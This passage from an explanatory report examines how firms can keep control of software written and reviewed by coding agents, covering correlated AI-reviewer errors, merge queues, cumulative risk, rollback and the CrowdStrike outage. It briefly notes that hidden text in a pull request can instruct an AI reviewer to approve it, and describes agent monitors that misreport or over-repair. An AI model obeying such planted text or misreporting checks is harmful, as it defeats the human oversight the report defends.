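The two middle correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which had AI judges choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. Together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at about 92% each, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of the three would have been right about 98% of the time. It was right 93.3% of the time, only about one percentage point more than a single judge.

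Those judges were comparing answers, and the correlation may be different for code changes. Researchers disagree about whether using a model from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's Gemini models shared with one another. Mixing strong and weak models made the errors much more independent, but the mixed group's vote was slightly less accurate than the three strong models' vote. A firm therefore shouldn't choose a reviewer just because it differs from the other models.

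Some direct evidence comes from reviews in paddo's logs, where a second model found a serious bug in 29 of the 51 changes or versions of changes that Claude had already reviewed. Twelve of the 29 came from one large pull request, and some bugs had entered the code between the two reviews. The logs also can't show how many of the bugs a second review by Claude would have found.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews by the same model with pairs by different models. The test used 30 pieces of work written by Claude, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather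 than from using two different models. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Even the mixed pair missed more than two-fifths of the errors, although Song matched findings to errors automatically and may have undercounted.

A firm can plant defects to measure how often its own reviewers miss the same ones. If two reviewers each miss 20 out of 100, and both miss the same 15, the second catches only five of the 20 the first missed. If their misses were independent, the second would catch 16 of those 20 on average.

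Tests are a better second check because they run the code, but an agent that misunderstands the task can write tests that repeat its mistake. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes research in which AI-written tests concentrated on the mistakes that models make and neglected those that people make. The same problem can affect the decision whether to involve a person. Anthropic lets teams approve their own product launches when Claude rates the security risk as low enough. If Claude misses a risk, it may both approve the code and advise that no one else needs to review it.

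### Files that instruct the agents

AI reviewers have done especially badly on files of instructions for coding agents. These are ordinary text files that list the commands an agent should run, the conventions it should follow and the parts of the code it should not change.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed such files in public projects. It collected 1,962 valid concerns that people had raised in the reviews and checked how many of them three AI reviewers would also raise. The AI reviewers, which ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had access to the whole repository and raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns.

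Reviewing these instructions takes far more judgement than reviewing code. A compiler rejects code that breaks the language's rules, and a test can show that a function returns the wrong number, but no such tool can establish whether an instruction is true, up to date or needed. One file contained an instruction to build the software with a version of Go that didn't exist when the instruction was written. Whether a rule is necessary depends on what the team wants, which the repository may not record. Reviewers also had no earlier version to compare in two-thirds of the pull requests, which only added text.

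Completeness and factual accuracy made up about a quarter of people's concerns but only 5% of those from AI reviewers, which commented much more often on structure.

An agent got no credit for a valid problem that no person had raised, so the recovery figures don't mean that AI reviewers miss 96% of faults in code. Yang and colleagues also turned off web access so that the agents couldn't find the original discussions, which stopped them from looking up facts such as Go's release history.

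People weren't protecting these files very well either, since over 70% of the changes received no substantive review from anyone. A firm should require a person to read every change to its agents' instructions, because one bad instruction can affect thousands of later changes and reading it takes only ten minutes.

### The case for ending routine human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026), a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, argues that agents are already good enough to replace human reviewers for most changes. Monperrus cites earlier research at Microsoft in which reviewers mostly commented on style and small improvements and seldom found deep errors in logic. An agent can read the full code, its history and its tests, then write a fix and try it. It works with the same care at any hour of the week.

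Monperrus considers it a dead end to have agents write code and people approve it. He argues that reviewers approve the code without much thought because it looks right and passes the tests, so their review causes delay and adds little safety. The signs of skimming at Salesforce and in the LeadDev survey support his claim that reviewers approve code without much thought.

The evidence that agents review well is thinner. Monperrus offers no new data and relies heavily on a benchmark in which agents fix known bugs in public projects, which is easier than noticing bugs that nobody has described. Monperrus also calls agents' reviews deterministic, but the models Khurdi tested were inconsistent from one run to the next.

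Monperrus accepts that a model may miss the faults it tends to create, and recommends requiring several independent agents to agree. The correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured make this safeguard weaker than it seems. AI reviewers also have a weakness specific to machines, because an attacker can hide text in a pull request that instructs the reviewer to approve it, and no defence fully prevents this.

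Even Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. For a bank under DORA, these exceptions could cover all of its software if its supervisor reads the rules as requiring a person to approve each change.

### Formal proof

Engineers faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when the FORTRAN compiler began to produce machine code that people had previously written by hand. Ferris and Bonilla (2026) recount in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* that as checking every instruction became less practical, researchers developed other safeguards, including standard test suites and mathematical proofs that a compiler was correct.

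A formal proof shows that a program has a stated property for every input the statement covers. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies each logical step using the same rules no matter who wrote the proof, so the firm has to trust the checker but not the agent. This removes the problem of shared blind spots in checking the proof. It also removes the problem of repeated attempts, because a sound checker rejects every wrong proof, however many the agent submits.

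For the bank's lending system, a proof could show that the old and new versions make the same decision on every possible application. That would rule out even rare faults that three days of real applications would usually miss.

Proofs have taken too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Agents that write both code and proofs could reduce that work, but each proof covers only the properties and conditions stated in it. For example, an agent might prove that a program cannot crash with a memory error, but only for inputs up to a set size and only if the program does one thing at a time.

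The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or wrong answers that don't involve a memory error, such as rejecting the wrong loan applicants.

A proof also can't correct a mistake in the specification, the precise statement of what the program should do. If the specification requires more than 660 points when the bank meant at least 660, the checker will accept a proof of a program that rejects everyone with exactly 660. An agent that writes the code, the specification and the proof can make the same mistake in all three. Someone who knows the bank's policy therefore has to read the specification, and agents shouldn't be able to edit it afterwards. The review takes little human time per change if the specification stays the same while agents make thousands of changes to the code.

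### Where people kept control

Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare practice where coding agents wrote the software for notes, scheduling and payroll. The person in charge had no formal training in software engineering and couldn't have built the system alone, so reading every line of code was not possible.

The operator approved the plan for each feature before an agent wrote the code. After the tests and a review by a separate agent, she tried the change on a private copy of the system and decided whether it could go live. She also decided which lessons the agents could save for later sessions. File permissions kept the agents away from real data, regardless of their instructions. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question without showing them one another's answers.

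This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved properly, but the worst failures involved things she couldn't see. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that anyone could restore the data. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so it would show 100% if ten out of 100 checks stopped running and the other 90 passed. In the most serious incident, a monitor wrongly classified a long-running task as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's work.

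The operator learned to verify its checks by recreating a fault and confirming that the right check failed. A firm can do this without reading much code. It can also keep a list of the checks that should run and block a release if any of them is missing. Monitors that can start repairs need a limit on how often they try.

The case involves one operator and one system, and Ferris and Bonilla don't claim that the process reduced defects or made the software secure. They found that the process's checks covered 69 of 84 items from four outside security standards and lists. The reviewing agents used the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so the gaps may be larger than anyone noticed.

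Anthropic also reserves some decisions for experts. Its *Running an AI-native engineering org* says that lawyers should weigh legal risks and specialists should review security-sensitive code. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examined what leading AI developers publish about their safeguards. The published documents describe the systems that restrict agents' access and commands, but not who writes the policies those systems enforce. Developers may well have assigned that job internally, but a regulated firm should be able to name the person responsible.

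### Keeping people's knowledge current

In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) observes that teams used to learn how their software fitted together as a side effect of reviewing one another's changes. When machines review the changes instead, that learning stops unless the team arranges it some other way.

The Claude Code team recognises this as one of the two purposes of review. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team also holds that nobody needs a complete mental model of the code. That is reasonable for a large system as a whole, which few people ever understood, but in the past somebody usually understood each part.

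Ferris and Bonilla cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. When participants later had to extend the program without the agents, most of their advantage disappeared.

Monperrus expects agents to fill the gap by explaining changes on request, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace the conversations that review used to start. But explanations on request help only someone who knows what to ask. An engineer at the bank who doesn't know that the lending threshold is also used in the rejection letters has no reason to ask about the letters.

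People also need this knowledge to assess the impact of a change, choose the properties that an envelope protects, or notice that a specification is wrong. They need it most urgently when the agents are unavailable or have caused an incident. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) no longer thinks that people must read every line, but maintains that a person must own the decision to ship each change. Someone who doesn't understand the system can own that decision only in name.

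A firm can give each important part of its software a human owner and set aside time for that person to study it. If 50 owners each spend two hours a week reading recent changes and explaining them to a colleague, the work takes 200 hours a week, including the colleagues' time, or the equivalent of five full-time staff. This total stays the same whether the agents make 1,000 or 30,000 changes a day. The owners should choose changes that altered how the system works, since a random sample would be mostly small repairs. They should also make some changes without an agent, to check whether they still can.

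## Shifting baselines, accumulated effects and rollback

A bank can review every change well and still end up with a system that nobody approved. Suppose one agent rewrites the eligibility checker while another changes the format of the credit scores it reads. Each change works with the version its reviewer saw, but together they make the system reject applicants who qualify. Even reviewers who know the system well won't catch this if neither has seen the change the other reviewed.

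### Assessing a system that keeps changing

At 30,000 merges a day, a day-long assessment is 30,000 changes out of date when it is finished. If the merges are spread evenly around the clock, about 208 occur during a ten-minute review. At the average firm in the FCA's sample, with 140 changes in an eight-hour day, about three would occur in the same time.

Most of those other changes don't affect the one under review. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of doing so. A ten-minute assessment then has an 81% chance of still being valid when it ends, an hour-long one has a 29% chance, and a day-long one has almost no chance. At 140 changes a day, even the day-long assessment would still be valid 87% of the time.

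The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the number of changes. A set of n changes contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so twelve times as many changes produce about 144 times as many pairs. The last column of the table assumes a conflict in one of every million pairs.

| Changes per day | Possible pairs | Conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 9,730 | One every 103 working days |
| 2,500 | 3.1 million | 3 a day |
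| 30,000 | 450 million | 450 a day |

Real software has fewer possible conflicts because most of its parts have little to do with one another. If 30,000 changes fall evenly across 1,000 fully separate parts, each part gets 30 changes and the number of pairs that could conflict drops to 435,000. The table also leaves out conflicts among three or more changes, and conflicts with changes from earlier days.

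Mergify, which sells tools for managing merges, reports that the rate at which merges break the main branch rises 16-fold with team size. This is consistent with conflicts growing with the number of pairs of changes, though large teams may also have more complicated software. Mergify also found that AI-assisted changes broke the main branch about half as often as other changes.

### Merge queues

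A merge queue deals with outdated test results by rerunning the tests just before merging a change. The simplest kind takes one change at a time, adds it to the latest version, runs the tests and merges it if they pass. Nothing else can merge in the meantime, so the queue merges exactly the version it tested. If each test run takes ten minutes, the queue can handle at most 144 changes a day. To handle 30,000, it would have to finish each run in under three seconds.

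Faster queues test many changes at once, each on the assumption that those ahead of it will pass. At 30,000 changes a day and ten minutes per test, about 208 changes would be under test at any moment. If 1% of changes fail, there is a one-in-eight chance that all the changes ahead of the last one pass. If any of them fails, the queue has to test the last change again without the failed one.

A queue can avoid much of this work by retesting only the changes that could affect one another. In *Merge, Don’t Queue*, Reis describes how Base Power, a home battery company with about 100 staff, built such a system after its heaviest users of agents began submitting over 200 pull requests a week. The company's build software works out each change's footprint, the parts of the codebase it can affect. The queue compares this footprint with those of all changes that have merged since it was first tested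 or are still being tested. If there is no overlap, the change merges within seconds without a second test; otherwise, the queue tests the combination.

At Base Power, 40% of merges skip the second test, and Reis expects more precise footprints to raise this above 70%. The median time to merge fell about tenfold. One engineer built the system in three weeks, so even a small firm could build something similar.

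The method can miss conflicts if the footprints are incomplete. For example, the bank's rejection letters might take the lending threshold from a shared database. The build software may find no link between the letters and the code that writes to the database, so conflicting changes to the two could be merged without being tested together. The bank would need to add such links by hand or run broader tests later.

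### Testing after the merge

Anthropic now relies more on automated tests between merge and deployment, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic ditched Git for its own version control system* (2026). The company found that a merge queue that locks the whole repository doesn't work at its volume, because hundreds or thousands of changes can merge while one set of tests runs. Claude usually fixes the conflicts. The Claude Code team can still use a merge queue because its product is in a separate repository.

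Testing has grown even faster than the number of merges. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the number of automated test and build jobs rose 25-fold in six months. TechSpot reports that these jobs fetch the code about 25 million times a day, or roughly 800 times per merge.

Testing after the merge means that faulty changes stay in the shared code for some time. Suppose 0.1% of merges break something and each fault takes half an hour to find and repair. At 2,500 merges a day, the main branch would contain at least one fault about 5% of the time. At 30,000, it would contain at least one about 46% of the time. Agents would regularly start work from faulty code, and some would waste time trying to fix problems they hadn't caused.

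Customers are safe from these faults as long as the firm releases only versions that have passed all the tests. The tests therefore have to run on one fixed version while newer changes keep arriving. The firm can get one by creating a release branch, a copy of the code that receives only chosen repairs. Meta's *Branching in a Sapling Monorepo* (2025) points out that branching a whole shared repository also freezes unrelated projects and dependencies, which soon go out of date. At 30,000 merges a day, a branch that spends three days in assessment falls 90,000 changes behind. If one of those is an urgent security fix, engineers have to copy it into the branch and test the new combination.

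### Small increases in risk that add up

Changes that don't conflict can still do harm together. If each of 1,000 changes multiplies the risk of an outage by 1.001, the risk rises to about 2.7 times its original level (1.001^1,000). At 30,000 merges a day, this would take 48 minutes. A reviewer could reasonably accept each change, and no ordinary test would detect a 0.1% increase in risk.

In practice, some changes also reduce risk. If half of the 1,000 changes multiply it by 1.001 and the other half by 0.999, the total risk hardly changes. Risk accumulates when an agent has a habit that consistently raises it. For example, an agent might fix each bug by adding a special case and never simplify the code afterwards, because every special case passes the tests.

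A firm can limit this kind of drift by also comparing each new version with a fixed reference, as the FDA's plans for AI devices do. The 5% limit on slowdown in the bank's envelope works this way. If the limit applied to each change separately, 15 changes could make the software more than twice as slow without any of them exceeding the limit.

A fixed reference can seem unfair to whoever comes last, because once earlier changes have used up the 5%, the bank has to block even a useful change that slows the software by only 0.1%. The bank can assign an agent to speed the software up again, or ask the people who approved the envelope to accept a new limit. If they agree every time, the reference no longer stops the drift.

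### How nuclear and device regulators count changes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits the risk that each change adds and also considers the total risk. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 (*RG 1.174, Rev. 3*) applies when an operator uses a risk calculation to support a change that needs NRC approval. One of the guide's main measures is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that would seriously damage a reactor's fuel.

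| Increase per reactor per year | The NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100,000 | It does not normally consider the change |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | It considers the change if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Less than 1 in a million | It considers the change unless the total seems to be well above 1 in 10,000 |

For accidents that would release a large amount of radiation early, the limits are ten times stricter. The guide calls for tracking cumulative effects even when each increase is very small. If a plant starts with a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 and each change adds 0.9 in a million, the frequency will pass 1 in 10,000 after 89 changes. A nuclear plant would probably take many years to make that many changes of this kind. The bank's agents, which make 40 changes a day, would reach 89 in just over two days.

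An operator may combine changes that raise risk with others that lower it, but the NRC expects an evaluation of the individual changes as well as the package, so that many small improvements don't mask a large increase in risk. It also expects the operator to monitor the plant afterwards, in case the risk calculation was wrong.

A software firm rarely has anything like a nuclear plant's risk model, but it could apply the same idea to a risk score like Meta's. If each score is the probability that a change will cause an incident, the scores add up to the expected number of incidents. At the incident rate in Meta's test data, 30,000 changes would cause about 50 incidents. A firm that would accept only ten incidents a day could stop releasing changes once the day's scores added up to ten. The probabilities would have to be accurate, whereas Meta mainly needed its scores to rank changes correctly.

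The FDA doesn't require any such calculation for successive changes to a device. Many moderate-risk devices reach the US market through a 510(k), an application showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already sold legally. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* tells makers to compare a modified device with the version the agency most recently cleared, and to assess the cumulative effect of every change since then. A maker needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA also explains this test in separate guidance on software.

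Suppose ten updates to an infusion pump each delay its alarm by half a second. Each change may seem insignificant compared with the previous version, but after the tenth, the alarm sounds five seconds later than it did on the device the FDA cleared. The maker has to consider whether the full five-second delay could harm a patient.

This method works well with coding agents because the number of changes doesn't affect the work of comparing two versions. The bank could compare today's lending software with the last version its staff fully assessed, whether agents had made ten changes since then or 10,000. It would still miss any gradual harm that the comparison doesn't measure, such as code becoming harder to understand. New reference versions can also hide drift. If the pump's maker gets clearance for the five-second delay, the next ten updates will be compared with the version that has that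 delay.

### Rates, totals and error budgets

The number of failures can grow even as the failure rate falls. If merges exactly double and the revert rate falls by exactly 40%, total reverts rise by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The Claude Code team gave only minimum figures for both changes, so its total could have risen or fallen. Similarly, if each AI-assisted change is half as likely to break the main branch but a team makes three times as many changes, the branch breaks 50% more often.

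If the volume of changes grows by a factor of k, the incident rate has to fall by 1 − 1/k to keep the total number of incidents constant. That is 50% if volume doubles and 92% if it grows twelvefold. For the average FCA firm to have no more incidents at 30,000 changes a day than at 140, its incident rate would have to fall from 1.6% to about one in 13,000 changes.

The revert rate is the better measure of how carefully the agents work, but the total number of reverts better reflects the effect on customers. Neither measures severity. Twelve reverts for small display errors matter less than ten for errors that each stopped people from paying their bills, so a firm should also record how many customers each problem affected and how long it lasted.

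An error budget turns a limit on total harm into a rule for when to stop making changes. Google's engineers popularised the idea for keeping online services reliable. A team decides how much failure it can tolerate. For example, a target of 99.9% availability over 30 days allows about 43 minutes of downtime. While any of that time remains, the team can release changes freely. Once it runs out, the team releases only repairs and urgent security fixes until downtime over the past 30 days falls below the limit again. Many teams slow down earlier, for instance when they have used half the budget.

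The bank could set a budget for wrong lending decisions, such as 0.01% of applications. At 10,000 applications a day, that allows 30 wrong decisions in 30 days. A fault that affects one application in 10,000 would use up the budget in a month, while one that affects 1% would use it up in about seven hours. This works at any volume of changes because the bank counts wrong decisions rather than changes.

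The bank can only use the budget to respond to harm it knows about. If it learns of wrong rejections through complaints three months later, agents could have made another 3,600 changes to the lending system by then. The bank can find errors sooner by having people recheck a few dozen decisions each day. A budget also doesn't work for some harms. A supervisor is unlikely to accept 30 unlawful rejections a month just because the bank budgeted for them, and a single leak of every customer's records would use up any budget. The bank has to prevent such harms, using something closer to the NRC's limits on predicted risk.

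When a firm stops releases, its agents can keep merging changes. If they merge 30,000 a day during a three-day stop, 90,000 changes will be waiting when releases resume. The firm should therefore also slow the agents, or assign them to repairs and tests.

### Gradual release of thousands of changes

Gradual release limits how many customers a fault can reach, but it takes time to work. The number of changes under observation at once is the number released per day times the number of days each is watched. A firm that watches each change for one day before releasing it to everyone has 140 under observation if it makes 140 changes a day, and 30,000 if it makes 30,000 a day. When something goes wrong, any of them could be the cause.

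How long a firm has to watch a new version depends on the fault. A few customers are enough to reveal a version that always crashes. But if a fault raises the share of a bank's loan applications that fail for technical reasons from 1% to 1.5%, the bank needs about 7,700 applications on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If a tenth of its 10,000 daily applications go to the new version, that takes nearly eight days. At 40 changes a day, over 300 changes would be under observation by then.

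If engineers can reproduce a fault, they can find its cause quickly even among thousands of changes. They test the version halfway through the list of changes, keep the half where the fault first appears, and repeat. This takes at most nine tests for 300 changes and 15 for 30,000. At 20 minutes per test, the longer search takes at most five hours.

The search is much less reliable when a fault appears only sometimes, because a test that passes by chance sends engineers to the wrong half of the changes. If two changes conflict, the search identifies whichever merged later, even if the earlier one contains the mistake. When several faults are present, engineers also have to tell their symptoms apart.

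Feature flags can separate the effects of different changes. The firm switches each change on for a random group of customers, independently of the other changes, and compares those who have it with those who don't. One customer can be in many of these experiments at once. But if the firm runs 30,000 comparisons a day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get about 1,500 false alarms daily. A stricter threshold would reduce them but would require more customers or more time.

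### What rollback can and can't undo

A firm can stop a fault by turning off the faulty change's flag, reverting the change or restoring the previous release. Turning off a flag is usually fastest, but it only works if someone put the change behind a flag beforehand. Reverting a change gets harder as others build on it. If a fault takes three days to show, agents may have merged 90,000 changes since. If one in a thousand of those depends on the faulty change, engineers have to revert or rewrite 90 more changes.

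Restoring the previous release avoids that work, but it also removes every good change in the new one, including security fixes. The old version may be unable to read data that the new one saved in another format. Firms therefore have to practise rollbacks with realistic data before they need one. According to InfoQ, Spotify responded to its growing number of changes partly by working on its rollback capacity.

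Rollback restores the earlier version of the software but doesn't undo what the newer version has already done. A bank can't simply cancel a loan it granted by mistake, and a clinician can't take back a wrong dose that a patient has swallowed. Someone who received a payment may have spent it. Suppose a fault causes a bank's new software to wrongly approve 1% of 10,000 daily loan applications. Sending only a tenth of the applications to the new version reduces the wrong approvals from 100 a day to 10, but the bank still has those loans after it rolls back.

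For effects like these, a firm has to delay the action itself. It can run the new version alongside the old one without acting on its results, or hold payments for a few hours so staff can stop them. A hospital could have the software suggest doses to a nurse before letting it control a pump. These delays affect customers, so they make most sense for the few actions the firm can't reverse.

### The CrowdStrike failure

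In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike caused one of the largest computer outages in history with a type of update that it did not release in stages. Its Falcon software runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage releases of Rapid Response Content, the files that help the program recognise new threats. The Hacker News (2024) quoted the company's description of this content as "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver".

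According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2024), the company released a routine content update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Windows computers that had received it crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million were affected, including machines at airlines, banks and hospitals.

The cause was a mismatch between changes made months apart. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a program version from February defined a new type of content with 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. Tests and earlier content updates didn't reveal this because they accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never needed to read it. One of the July files required a specific value there, so the program tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. The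 tool that checked new content had approved the file because it was also designed for 21 values.

Four earlier updates of the same type had worked without revealing the fault. Releasing the July file to even a small group of Windows computers first would very probably have exposed it, because the crash was immediate and obvious.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes after releasing it, but its customers took much longer to recover. The withdrawal protected computers that hadn't yet downloaded the update. Many of the others crashed each time they restarted, often before they could receive a repair, so staff had to go to the machines and delete the file by hand. According to CrowdStrike, about 99% of the affected software was back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

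CrowdStrike (2024) promised to send future content to a small test group first and then release it in stages while monitoring the results. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that the company had added deployment stages and acceptance checks by August. Staged release means that some customers get protection against new threats later. A first stage of a few minutes would keep that delay short and still catch a fault that crashes nearly every computer it reaches.

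Other firms also control changes to settings less strictly than changes to code. The bank's lending threshold and the instructions its coding agents follow could both be settings. If changing either can do as much damage as a code change, it needs the same stages of release.

### Controlling releases instead of merges

Since most harm to customers begins with a release, a firm could let agents merge freely and have people approve only the releases. One release a day would require one decision, whether it contained 140 changes or 30,000. The approvers would also have a fixed version to assess and time to review the test results.

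An informal experiment at SmolForge, which proposes a new way of delivering agents' code, suggests that agents also have less reason to track a changing baseline when they can't release their own work. Six agents worked on separate tasks, from login to the release system, and all of them could deploy. They spent much of their effort working out which version was live and whether another agent was deploying. After the developers allowed only the agent on the release task to deploy, three tasks finished quickly and two more were ready to wait for release. A single trial can't show how general this effect is.

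The main problem is that infrequent releases become very large. In the FCA's data, major changes led to incidents more than twice as often as changes overall, and firms that released smaller changes more often tended to do better. A simple calculation also supports small releases. Suppose each change has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a serious fault that the tests miss, and the firm merges 30,000 changes a day.

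| Time between releases | Changes in each release | Chance of no serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 104 | 99% |
| 1 hour | 1,250 | 88% |
| 1 day | 30,000 | 5% |
| 1 week | 210,000 | Less than one in a billion |

Serious faults average three a day in every case. If the firm rolls back a whole release whenever it finds a serious fault, it withdraws 95% of daily releases but only 12% of hourly ones. With hourly releases, most good changes therefore reach customers without being delayed by a fault in another change.

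A person who approves a daily release also can't know much about what is in it. At one second per change, just reading the titles of 30,000 changes would take more than eight hours. The approver has to rely on the tests, the risk scores and a summary that an agent has probably written.

Free merging also carries risks before release. Faulty or malicious code can do damage if test machines run it with access to passwords or customer data, and the longer bad code stays in the shared codebase, the more agents build on it. A firm that delays human control until release therefore still needs automated checks at the merge and test machines with no access to anything valuable.

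A firm can avoid the largest bundles by releasing each system separately. If 30,000 daily changes are spread evenly over 100 systems that can work with one another's older versions, each system gets 300 a day, or about a dozen an hour. Software could release most of these changes in small batches, while people decide on releases for the few systems whose effects the firm can't undo. At 40 changes a day, the bank's lending software could be released daily and one person would have time to understand each release, since reading the changes at ten minutes each would take less than seven hours.

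As with an envelope, the bank's supervisor would have to accept that one approval covers every change in the release. The bank would have to list those changes in its records. If an agent adds even a small fix after the approval, the bank has to test and approve the release again.
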